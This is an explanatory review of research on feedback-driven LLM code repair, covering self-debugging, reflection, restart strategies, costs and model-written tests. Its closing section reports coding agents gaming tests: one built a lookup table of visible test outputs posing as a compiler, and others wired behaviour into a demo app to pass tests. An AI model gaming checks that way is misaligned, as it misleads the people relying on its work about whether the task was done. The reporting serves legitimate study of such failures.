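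A wrong output doesn't show whether the program has a small mistake or uses the wrong algorithm. In the sorting problem from Zheng and colleagues, the model's first program sorted the list first, which destroyed the order it needed to work out the moves. The feedback contained two rows of numbers, and nothing in them indicated that sorting the list was the mistake. The expected output was also only one of many valid answers, so a correct program could have printed something different.

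Passing tests show which behaviour a repair has to preserve. They help locate the fault only if they run some parts of the program and not others.

A model that is given the values of variables from a run doesn't have to simulate the program itself. Adnan and Kuhn write these values as comments beside the lines that produced them, shortening long sequences to the first four values and the last two. With these comments, their models resubmitted exactly the same program in 8% of repair attempts on BigCodeBench, down from 28%. Another method, LDB, splits the program into blocks and asks the model to find the faulty one.

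But the model still has to know what the values should be. On the LiveCodeBench problems that earlier repair had failed to solve, 28.5% of programs passed the public tests with a trace and 27.8% without one. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that these programs mostly use the wrong algorithm, in which case the trace would accurately show the wrong steps, but they didn't classify the failures to check.

Extra feedback can even do harm if it is irrelevant. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which models had one chance to repair each of 394 faulty Python programs.

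| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Request to fix the code, no details | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| Test results | 60.4 | 66.6 |
| Warnings from a code checker | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Comments in the style of a human reviewer | 50.2 | 56.0 |

Test results helped by three to four points, while reviewer comments and code checker warnings did worse than no details. The comments came from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and may often have been wrong. The code checker examines a program without running it, so its warnings may have been unrelated to the failure. In a smaller experiment with logical errors in 50 Java programs, test results had no significant advantage over a request without details.

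### Self-Debugging

Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Berkeley were among the first to make this loop work by prompting alone. Their method, Self-Debugging, shows the model a few worked examples of debugging and then has it repeat three steps: write a program, explain it, and receive or write feedback on whether it is correct. They allowed up to ten turns, but most successful repairs took no more than three.

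The explanation step imitates "rubber duck debugging", in which programmers find mistakes by explaining their code line by line to a toy duck. It matters most when there are no tests, as with database queries. One example asks for the customers who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first query returns customers who have an order with either status. The model explains the query, identifies the mismatch with the question, and replaces "or" with "and". This second query returns an empty table because no single order can have both statuses. The correct third version finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps those in both.

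On Spider, a benchmark of such queries, explanation raised Codex's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1% overall and by nine points on the hardest questions. The other three models gained 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the result depends heavily on Codex.

Gains were larger when tests were available. The next table covers the translation problems and MBPP, a set of 500 small Python tasks, each with one test shown to the model and two hidden.

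| Feedback | Translation, Codex | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debugging | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Right or wrong only | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Test result | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Test result and explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
| Test result and imagined trace | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

In three of the four columns, most of the improvement came from learning that the program was wrong and trying again. The exception was GPT-4 on translation, which gained 7.9 points from seeing the details of the failed test. Explanation changed the scores by less than two points when test results were available. The trace in the last row is the model's prediction of what the program would do rather than a record of a run, which may be why it lowered Codex's translation score.

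Most repairs fixed small mistakes. In the two samples that the team classified, between 62% and 69% of successful repairs corrected a wrong output, typically in a program that was already close to right, and the rest fixed crashes.

The paper claims that Self-Debugging can match methods that generate more than ten times as many programs. On Spider, debugging a single query did as well as generating 16 and choosing the one with the most common result. The saving in tokens is much smaller than the saving in programs, because each debugging turn also produces an explanation and a comparison with the question, and the prompt contains nine worked examples.

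### Reflexion and its written lessons

Self-Debugging keeps the failed program and its feedback in the model's context. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds a written lesson that the model uses in its next attempt. One copy of the model makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and another copy writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. Reflexion usually keeps one to three lessons, because models at the time could process only short texts.

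In one example from a text-based household game, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picks up the mug, goes to another desk and tries to use a lamp that isn't there. It then writes a lesson saying that it should have looked for the lamp first, and that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second attempt it goes straight to desk 1 and succeeds. The lesson contains both a better plan and the lamp's location, and either might account for the success.

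For programming, Reflexion has the model first write up to six tests of its own. After a failure, the model sees its last program, the test results and one lesson drawn from the failure. With GPT-4, this raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions, from 80.1% to 91.0%. That was a record in 2023, but *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the best scores on this benchmark are now above 95%. On MBPP, Reflexion lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%, because too many wrong programs passed the model's own tests.

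Those comparisons set several attempts against one. To find out what the lessons themselves contribute, Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the language Rust:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 60% |
| Lessons without tests | 52% |
| Tests without lessons | 60% |
| Tests and lessons | 68% |

Without tests, the model couldn't tell when its program was already correct, and it broke some correct programs by continuing to edit them. Shinn and colleagues conclude that trial and error without reflection is ineffective on harder tasks. A difference of four problems is weak evidence for that, and Chen and colleagues got clear gains from test results without any explanation. Learning from lessons also seems to require a fairly capable model, since the small model StarChat-beta scored 26% on HumanEval with and without Reflexion.

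### The loop in current coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex (OpenAI's newer product, which shares the old model's name) run the same cycle on whole software projects. They inspect the files, edit them, run tests and revise. Unlike the models in the fixed loop, these agents decide what to run and when, and they often write a short script to reproduce a bug before trying to fix it.

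In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 7,745 records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in public software projects. Agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task, but the average ranged from 2.0 for one agent using GPT-5.2 to 18.7 for another using Claude 4 Sonnet.

The team then had agents repair 200 faults with and without the ability to run the project's code. Claude Code fixed 64% when it could run the code and 63% when it couldn't, and it used 56% fewer tokens when it couldn't. Across Claude Code and Codex, the difference in repair rate was 1.25 percentage points, or a net five repairs in 400 attempts, which could easily be due to chance.

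This doesn't make test results useless in general. More than half of these tasks took only one edit, so there was little for feedback to correct. The agents also tended to run tests that missed the problem. Of the repairs that failed the official tests, 81% to 100% had passed the agent's own checks. The faults came from well-known Python projects, and running the code may matter more in a project the model has never seen.

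Self-Debugging's explanation step has probably become less distinct, because newer models already reason in writing before they act. Agents still store lessons as Reflexion does, including some outside programming. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that controls household devices and keeps only its three most recent lessons.

### Other programs that can give feedback

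The loop works wherever software can check a model's output automatically, though the quality of the check varies:

- **Databases** return an error or a table. A table shows that the query ran, but without a known answer the model has to judge whether the contents make sense.
- **Compilers**, which translate source code into a form a machine can run, catch errors before the program starts. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes feedback ranging from bare success or failure to the reason and location of each error, and lists systems that use it to repair designs for computer chips. The survey also notes that pointing out an error without any hint of how to resolve it helps only a little.
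- **Proof checkers** such as Lean verify every step of a mathematical proof. A rejected proof comes back with the failing step and what remains to be shown. An accepted one is correct for every case, so no private tests are needed, although a person still has to check that the formal statement says what they meant.
- **GPU programs**, which run on the graphics processors used for AI, have to be fast as well as correct. The software compares their output with that of a slower, trusted program and measures the running time, so the model can keep improving a program that already works.

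## Is it better to repair a failed program or to start again?

When a program fails its tests, the software can show the model what went wrong and ask for a repair, or it can discard the program and ask for a new one. Small models have done better with new attempts. Stronger models do about as well with repair as with new attempts, and sometimes slightly better. Coding agents partway through a long task should usually continue, because restarting discards the information they have gathered about the project.

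### What repair has to beat

Repair pays when its chance of success per unit of cost is higher than that of a fresh attempt after the same failure:

r / cᵣ > f / c_f

Here r and f are the chances that a repair and a fresh attempt succeed, and cᵣ and c_f are their costs. Both chances must be measured on problems the model has just failed, because a failure is evidence that the problem is hard.

Suppose a model solves half of all problems with probability 0.6 per try and never solves the other half. Its first try succeeds 30% of the time. Out of 100 problems, 70 remain, of which 20 are solvable. A second fresh try solves 60% of those 20, which is 12 of the 70, or 17%. After one failure, a repair that uses as much compute as a fresh try is therefore the better choice if it succeeds more than 17% of the time. After two failed fresh tries, this threshold drops to 8%. If a repair uses twice as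 much compute as a fresh try, it must succeed more than 34% of the time after one failure to solve more problems per unit of compute.

Real tasks can be almost as polarised as this. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 software faults. The agent fixed 77 of the faults in all eight runs and 28 in none.

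### Small gains once repair is paid for

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh attempts at equal budgets, using Code Llama 13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on APPS, a set of Python problems that range from introductory exercises to contest questions. The model first wrote several programs. For each one that failed, it wrote one or more explanations of the error, each with a repaired program. Every program counted towards the budget, and the baseline was the same number of independent programs.

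Repair worked best with many initial programs and few repairs of each. On 300 APPS problems, when GPT-4 wrote ten initial programs and repaired each once, its pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent programs. A larger set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is close enough to correct to be repaired.

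The largest relative gains from repair were about 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS, and at small budgets repair often didn't help or made results worse. Explanations also use tokens, so a second comparison measured the budget in generated tokens. The broad pattern was the same, but repair looked somewhat worse when the model worked on one program at a time. Neither comparison counts the tokens the model reads.

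### Diagnosis as the bottleneck

Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models could edit a program well enough but couldn't identify what was wrong with it. To test this, they had stronger models explain the errors. On HumanEval, Code Llama's repairs succeeded 9.1% of the time with its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's.

They then asked 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the errors in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% with its own. Only two of the 80 human explanations contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a solution. GPT-4's own explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 for the participants.

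In one case where GPT-4's advice was wrong, the task was to name the candidate with more votes than any other. The program required more than half of all votes, so it announced a runoff when the leader had 4 votes out of 11. GPT-4 advised requiring at least half instead, but the program would still have announced a runoff.

The participants could read two of GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the human result reflects some help from the model. Instead of borrowing a stronger model's diagnosis, one could also have the stronger model write the program.

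### Three turns and a prompt to think

Zheng and colleagues studied harder contest problems and looked at prompts as well as budgets. They tried eight prompts that have the model reason before it writes code, for example by restating the problem or describing the helper functions it will need. They combined these with six instructions about the code itself, such as writing a weak solution first and then a better one. Either kind could be left out, which makes 63 combinations.

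The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice between repair and fresh attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, pass@100 was 48.9% with no extra prompt, 43.5% with the worst prompt combination and 54.1% with the best. The best combination lowered the success rate of a single sample from 16.7% to 16.1%. No combination was best for every model.

In a test to find the best number of turns, Llama 3.1 70B could write 100 programs and submit ten of them. It scored highest with at most three turns per run, which allows about 33 separate runs. When only submissions counted toward the budget, and not the programs written along the way, the score kept rising with more turns.

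The next table shows the percentage of CodeContests problems solved when each method may write three programs and submit one.

| Method | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 27.6 | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| Independent programs with reasoning prompts | 29.0 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
| Plain repair | 23.1 | 29.5 | 35.4 |
| Repair with reasoning prompts | 31.5 | 31.5 | 40.1 |

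Plain repair lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.5 points, or about seven of the 165 problems, and raised the scores of the two Llama models by a little over two points each. With reasoning prompts, repair was the best method for all three. The version that worked best for the Llama 3.1 models uses these prompts only after a failure. On the second attempt, the prompt asks for a solution that respects guidelines such as a reasonable running time, and on the third, it asks for a naive solution and then ways to improve it. Adding a second reasoning prompt before the first program lowered Llama 3.1 70B's score by two points.

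This budget counts programs and leaves out the text the model writes while reasoning, so some of the advantage may come from extra tokens.

### Stuck on the first idea

A failed program in the context can keep the model from trying a different approach. Zheng and colleagues measured how similar each program was to the one before it, after standardising variable names, and found that the programs were more similar when the feedback was more detailed. Small edits can fix a slip but not a wrong algorithm. With 300 programs and 100 submissions, Llama 3.1 70B solved 55.9% of problems when it learned only that a program had failed, 56.2% when it saw the failed tests and 54.8% when it saw a debugger's record of variable values. These differences are small, and the extra detail brought no clear improvement.

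*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of seeing the failed program from the effect of the test results. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder had up to eight retries on each of 378 small Python tasks. The table shows the percentage solved, with thousands of generated tokens in brackets.

| What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 74.9 (63) | 77.8 (76) | 82.0 (49) |
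| The failed program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8 (90) | 70.9 (89) | 80.2 (59) |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8 (129) | 73.5 (84) | 81.0 (55) |
| The same, with a request to diagnose the error first | 68.8 (345) | 74.3 (284) | 82.8 (122) |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks on its first try. Repair with test output appears to raise this by 12 points, but fresh attempts raised it by 18. Merely seeing the failed program lowered the two smaller models' scores by six to seven points, and giving them the test output was not significantly better, statistically, than telling them only that the program had failed. Repair did this poorly even though the feedback had the advantage of quoting failures from the same tests that determined the score.

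When the models could see their failed program, they often copied it, and 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Lengthening the prompt with solutions to other tasks had no effect, so prompt length doesn't explain the loss. Asking the models for a diagnosis reduced the copying a little but used two to five times as many tokens as a fresh attempt.

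At 7B parameters, the penalty had nearly disappeared. Across six setups from two model families, it shrank steadily as first-try accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point. Six data points are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation fits the results for larger models.

### Does the old result still hold?

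Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, compared up to five attempts with error messages against five independent samples on HumanEval.

| Model | Repair | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 79.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6 | 86.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7 | 92.7 |

The weakest model again did better with fresh samples, while the others did as well or better with repair. The 70B model's lead amounts to four of the 164 problems. The two methods also used different temperatures, 0 for repair and 0.8 for sampling.

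Arimbur reports that repair used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than sampling, but repair stopped at the first success, while sampling apparently always made five attempts. Llama 3.3 70B solves about five in six problems on its first try. If sampling had also stopped at the first success, it would probably have used around 70,000 tokens with this model instead of 231,000, which is fewer than the 112,000 that repair used.

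How often repair succeeds depends on the kind of error. The models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, 66% of those with invalid syntax and 45% of those that ran but gave a wrong result. It may therefore be sensible to repair crashes and start again after wrong answers, though the experiment didn't test how often a fresh attempt would have solved the same problems.

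Models that reason at length before answering may well diagnose their errors better, but the evidence is thin. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 17.1 points from repair on HumanEval, the most of the seven models Arimbur tested. However, its reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from finding the code in its first response, so some of those repairs may have fixed only the format. Arimbur also ran Qwen3 with extended reasoning turned off and left the Gemini models out of the comparison with independent samples. The evidence for an exception is stronger for models trained on repair loops. Zheng and colleagues' Llama model gained nothing from plain repair before such training and 3.5 points after it.

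The 2023 finding still holds for small models without special training. For capable models, repairing a short program now seems to work about as well as starting again. None of these studies fairly compares the two approaches on a model that reasons at length.

### Debugging decay and restarts

Most of the benefit of repair comes early. In Arimbur's tests, the first two repairs brought 76% to 95% of the total gain. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve:

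E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

E₀ is the success rate of the first attempt, t is the number of repairs so far and λ is the rate of decay. The number of repairs after which effectiveness has fallen by θ per cent is

t_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

rounded up. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so half the effectiveness is gone after one repair and 80% after two. Most of the 18 models in the study lost 60% to 80% within two or three attempts.

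The success rate of repair can fall from one attempt to the next even if repair isn't getting worse, because easy problems are solved first and the remaining ones are harder for any method. In the example with solvable and unsolvable problems, the success rate of fresh attempts falls from 30% to 17%, 8% and then 4%, with no debugging involved. Showing that restarting is better therefore requires comparing it directly with repair.

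Adnan and Kuhn tested restarts with nine models and six attempts per problem. Once the effectiveness of repair had fallen by a chosen amount, the software cleared the conversation and began again from the problem statement. Restarting after a 50% fall raised final accuracy by an average of four points, and restarting after an 80% fall raised it by 3.5. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, from 72.6% to 82.3%, while models that already solved over 90% of the problems gained little. Restarts beat continued repair, but the experiment didn't compare them with six fresh attempts, and Verma's results suggest that they might not beat those for small models.

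The simplest mixed strategy is to restart at a fixed point. REx, a more flexible method that Arimbur describes, chooses after each result whether to repair an existing program or write a new one. It uses Thompson sampling, which picks each option roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be the best, given the results so far.

### What an execution turn costs

A repair chain reads more than fresh attempts do, because each turn adds to the transcript. Let the problem take Q tokens, each program A and each piece of feedback F. Over T turns the model writes TA tokens and reads

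TQ + (A + F) · T(T − 1)/2

If a problem takes 500 tokens, each program 400 and each round of feedback 100, a model reads 7,500 tokens and writes 2,000 over a chain of five turns. Over five fresh attempts, it reads 2,500 and writes 2,000. The chain uses 2.1 times as many tokens in total.

Caching removes most of this difference, because a chain only adds text to the end. In the example, the software has to process only 900 uncached input tokens: the problem and four pieces of feedback. The reduction is much larger for coding agents. An agent that takes 100 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each would process about 5 million input tokens without caching and about 100,000 with it. However, cached results usually expire after a while, so they can be lost if a test run between two turns is slow.

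Repair turns also have to run one after another. If writing a program takes 20 seconds and testing it takes a minute, five turns take 400 seconds, while five parallel attempts take 80 if five sandboxes are free. Testing five programs uses the same total machine time in both cases, but a chain of repairs can stop as soon as a program passes, and parallel attempts have all started by then. Fresh attempts made one at a time can also stop early, but they are as slow as a chain.

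Parallel attempts at work on whole software projects take a lot of computation. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that each one may need many tool calls, a long context and repeated use of the environment. Its method scores possible next actions during a run and drops the weak ones, instead of completing several runs and choosing among them.

Allowing longer runs helps more at first than adding parallel runs. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports large gains from raising an agent's limit from 25 to 150 turns, with little improvement beyond 125. *SWE-Lego* (2026) compares combinations of turns and parallel runs that take the same elapsed time, and finds that extra turns help most while the limit is low. Once that benefit levels off, most further improvement comes from parallel runs.

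### Coding agents: carry on or restart?

A coding agent may spend a long time reading files before it has a program to test, so the question for agents is often whether to abandon a run that looks unpromising. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this using 147,002 recorded runs on real software faults. They trained a monitor to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of a run, then calculated what would have happened if they had replaced the lower-scoring half of the runs with new ones. Continuing and restarting each had a total of 75,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of faults fixed.

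| Agent software and model | Carry on | Restart the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder-480B | 46.2 | 41.5 |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-122B | 28.7 | 20.7 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5-122B | 27.2 | 20.2 |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1 | 35.8 |

Across all the budgets and thresholds tested, continuing fixed more faults at a lower average cost than starting again in 216 of 224 cases. A new run has only 55,000 tokens left and has to explore the project again.

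The monitor also couldn't pick the right runs to stop. Given a successful and a failed run on the same fault, it rated the successful one higher 50% of the time, no better than chance. A fine-tuned language model did no better. Early signs give some indication of which faults are hard, but a replacement run on a hard fault will probably fail too.

The budget counts each message once. Without caching, the software would have to process the whole transcript again at every step, and a single 75,000-token run would require processing about 1.6 times as many tokens as a 20,000-token run followed by a 55,000-token one. This would weaken the case for continuing a run rather than starting again.

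However, well-timed restarts can help. Shen and colleagues took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B, with its extended reasoning turned off, and rebuilt the exact state of the computer after selected steps. They let the agent continue many times from each state to estimate its chance of success, then compared this with the chance that a new run would succeed in the remaining steps. This is the same comparison as in the rule for repair, but it uses measurements instead of guesses.

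Thirty of the runs reached a point, after seven steps on average, where restarting looked at least ten percentage points better than carrying on. The team restarted the agent 240 times at these points, and it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% when it carried on.

That point is hard to find. Measuring it in one run took an average of 331 continuations, far more than anyone would use to fix a fault. The team estimated that methods needing less computation would lower the success rate. Restarting every run at step 10 would lower it by seven points, because this also discards runs that were going to succeed. Restarting wherever a strong language model identified the first mistake would lower it by three to eight points.

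In 35 of the 47 runs, the biggest fall in the chance of success came no later than the agent's first edit, typically when it settled on a wrong diagnosis while reading files. At that stage the agent has no changed program to test, so execution feedback can't reveal the mistake. For later in the run, *Failure as a Process* (2026) suggests that an agent should question its diagnosis instead of attempting another repair if it has spent much longer on a recovery than successful recoveries usually take.

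### Restarting without losing the work

A restart can reuse work from the failed run. Srinivasan and colleagues cite FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that stops runs that seem to be failing but passes their code edits on to the next run. With Qwen3.6-27B, this raised the share of faults fixed from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the edits reached only 66.8%. Small models writing short functions did worse with an old program in the context, but in a large project the old edits may also record hours of useful exploration that the next run would otherwise have to repeat.

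A record of changed source files misses other work an agent may have done, such as installing packages, filling a database or starting a service. *Returning to Development States* (2026) therefore proposes saving the whole sandbox at several points. If a run fails, a new agent starts from one of the more promising saved states. *SWE-Replay* (2026), which also reuses earlier runs, reports a higher success rate than repeated runs from scratch, at up to 17.4% lower cost.

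## What happens when the tests are missing or unreliable?

Execution feedback is only as good as the check behind it, and the check can let a model down in three ways:

- There are no tests. Running the program can still reveal a crash or an endless loop, but not a wrong result.
- Some tests have wrong expected outputs, so a correct program fails.
- The tests are right but too few, so a wrong program passes.

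A model can fill the first gap by writing its own tests, but some of those will be wrong.

### Tests that the model writes

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote ten tests for each problem in HumanEval and MBPP. Between 91% and 98% of the inputs were valid, but only 77% to 90% of the expected outputs were right. All ten expected outputs were right for 44% to 59% of problems.

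Errors in model-written tests cluster on certain problems. On HumanEval, GPT-4o got 89.8% of the expected outputs in its tests right. If its errors were independent, only 34% of its sets of ten tests would be error-free, but 59% were. Asking for 20 tests instead of ten lowered the share of error-free sets to 48%, because the extra tests covered more difficult edge cases.

The researchers compared two ways of using these tests. In the first, the model learns after the run that its program failed, with or without the details of the failed test. In the second, the model sees the test input and the values of the variables during the run, but not the verdict or the expected output, which is the least reliable part of the test.

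The table shows the percentage of problems solved after up to two repairs. HumanEval+ has the same basic problems as HumanEval but many more hidden tests, and the LiveCodeBench problems come from programming contests.

| Benchmark and model | No repair | Pass or fail | Details of the failure | Variable values only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 87.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| HumanEval+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 86.6 | 79.3 | 87.2 |
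| HumanEval+, Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 69.5 | 67.1 | 74.4 |
| HumanEval+, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 79.3 | 75.6 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o | 46.0 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.8 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, Llama 3 70B | 30.2 | 27.8 | 27.8 | 30.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 35.8 | 34.7 | 32.0 | 36.4 |

On the basic problems, repair based on the models' own verdicts always lowered the score, and adding details of the failure lowered it more than a verdict alone in seven of the eight rows. Claude rose from 89.0% to 94.5% when the details came from the benchmark's own tests, so detail is not harmful in itself. Reading variable values mostly avoided the drop but gained little, and a gain of 0.6 points on HumanEval+ is one problem.

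A wrong test can lead a model to break a correct program. In one example, GPT-4o had to write a program to find the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. For the list 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, that is position 4, counting from 0. GPT-4o's program was correct, but one of its tests expected 1 instead of 4. After seeing the failure, the model abandoned its correct reading of the task and rewrote the program to match the test. When it saw only the variable values, it left the program unchanged.

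### What a failed test is worth

Suppose a program is correct 70% of the time and a test is correct 80% of the time, independently. Suppose also that a correct test catches every wrong program, and that every program fails a wrong test, because a program will rarely produce exactly the wrong output that the test expects.

| | Right test (80%) | Wrong test (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right program (70%) | 56%, passes | 14%, fails |
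| Wrong program (30%) | 24%, fails | 6%, fails |

The program fails 44% of the time, and it is wrong in only 30 of every 44 failures, or 68%. If a correct test catches only half of the wrong programs, that share drops to 18 in 32, or 56%, and 18% of the programs that pass are wrong.

Errors in a model's program and errors in the test it writes are probably not independent. A model that has misunderstood the task may put the same misunderstanding into both, and the wrong program will then pass.

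A single wrong test in a set of ten is enough to fail a correct program. If 59% of test sets are free of errors, as with GPT-4o on HumanEval, a correct program fails 41% of the time. If 70% of programs are correct and all the wrong ones fail, only 51% of the programs that fail are actually wrong.

How much a failed test reveals also depends on how likely the program was to be correct before the test. With one test and the original assumptions, a program that fails is wrong 92% of the time if only 30% of programs are correct, but 36% of the time if 90% are. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, who found that most of the programs that failed the models' own tests on HumanEval and MBPP were correct. Models make more real mistakes on contest problems, and GPT-4o's score on those of medium difficulty rose from 33.1% to 40.0% when it received only verdicts.

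Repair can raise accuracy even when many test failures are false alarms. Let s be the chance that the model fixes a wrong program and b the chance that it breaks a correct one. In the example with one test, repair raises accuracy if 0.30s > 0.14b, so s must be more than about half of b. If 90% of programs are correct, s must be more than 1.8 times b.

### Letting programs and tests check each other

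When a model writes many programs and many tests, software can check them for agreement. *CodeT* (2022) introduced the best-known version of this method, which runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass, then takes the final program from the highest-scoring group. For example, four programs that pass the same six tests score 24 and five programs that pass the same four tests score 20, so the final program comes from the group of four.

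The same agreement can also filter out tests that look invalid, as in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026). But this is circular, because finding good programs requires good tests and vice versa. If most of the programs and tests share a misreading, agreement favours the mistake. *S\** (2025) reports that choosing programs by generated tests gave no improvement over choosing any program that passed the public tests. It did better by generating inputs on which two programs behave differently, which avoids predicting the right output in advance.

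Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACES*, give tests different weights. The usefulness of a test is

δ = α − β

where α is the chance that a right program passes it and β the chance that a wrong one does. A test that every program passes has a δ of zero. One with a flawed expected output can still be useful if right programs pass it more often than wrong ones.

δ can't be calculated without knowing which programs are correct, so the method sets one test aside, ranks the programs by the other tests, and checks whether higher-ranked programs tend to pass the one set aside. If they don't, the method gives that test less weight. With about 200 GPT-3.5 programs per HumanEval problem, this method chose a correct program 84.1% of the time, compared with 78.0% for CodeT and 80.5% for counting passes. The supporting proof assumes that results on different tests are independent among correct programs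 and among incorrect ones. A shared misreading would violate that assumption.

A bigger improvement comes from a model that examines each program separately. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Arbiter, a 35-billion-parameter model that runs experiments on a program and then accepts or rejects it. When it rejects one, it usually has to supply an input that should make the program fail. The table shows how often each method chose a correct program from 64 candidates on LiveCodeBench.

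| Method | Programs by Qwen3-30B | Programs by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 66.2 | 74.7 |
| CodeT | 70.5 | 79.2 |
| Best earlier method | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| Arbiter, one review per program | 82.6 | 87.7 |
| Arbiter, eight reviews per program | 84.6 | 89.3 |
| Perfect choice | 86.3 | 92.6 |

With one review per program, Arbiter closes 82% of the gap between random and perfect choice for the smaller model's programs and 73% for the larger model's. However, the comparison doesn't hold compute equal across methods, and the scores for CodeT and the best earlier method come from another paper's sets of programs. Responses in training were typically about 13,000 to 17,000 tokens long, so reviewing each of 64 programs once would take around a million tokens per problem.

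Arbiter can prove that a program is wrong by finding a valid input that breaks it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the program is right.

Even recent coding agents struggle to write checks for real projects. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four agents a written requirement, the project's code and a reference program, and asked for checks that would accept every program meeting the requirement and reject all others. No agent succeeded on more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The agents caught most violations but also rejected valid programs, because they tended to copy the reference program's behaviour into their checks. When the reference program itself broke the requirement, success rates fell by 19 to 31 percentage points.

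*TDD-Agent* (2026) lets the agent revise the tests as well as the program after a failure. The agent can then correct a bad test, but it could also weaken a good one.

### Passing without solving the task

A small test set can let wrong programs pass even when nobody is trying to exploit it. GPT-4o solves 91.5% of MBPP problems when judged by the original tests, but 76.5% when judged by an extended set with 35 times as many tests, so about one in six of its apparent successes was wrong.

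More tests of the same kind may not help. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. The compiler passes a standard suite of more than 900 programs, all of them valid. It scored 83.3% on hidden tests, losing points mainly because it accepts invalid code, such as a call with three arguments to a function that takes two.

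*SpecBench* consists of 30 large tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, and the hidden ones combine features. Agents nearly always did well on the visible tests. On a database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled joining tables and grouping rows in separate pieces of code that shared no information.

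Deliberate exploits were rarer and more extreme. One agent built a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and looked up their outputs in a 2,900-line table. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but discarded it because its visible score was lower.

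Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which is too broad, because many programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones are just incomplete. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that this pattern isn't evidence of cheating by itself.

In *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), agents had to build a reusable library for interactive tables, and 222 tests checked its behaviour through a demonstration app. Without access to the tests, the agents built real libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed 221 or 222, but in seven of the 12 the agent put some of the behaviour directly into the app and left that part of the library unused or missing. This happened in five of six runs with GPT-5.5 and two of six with Claude Opus 4.7.

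### Measuring exploitation

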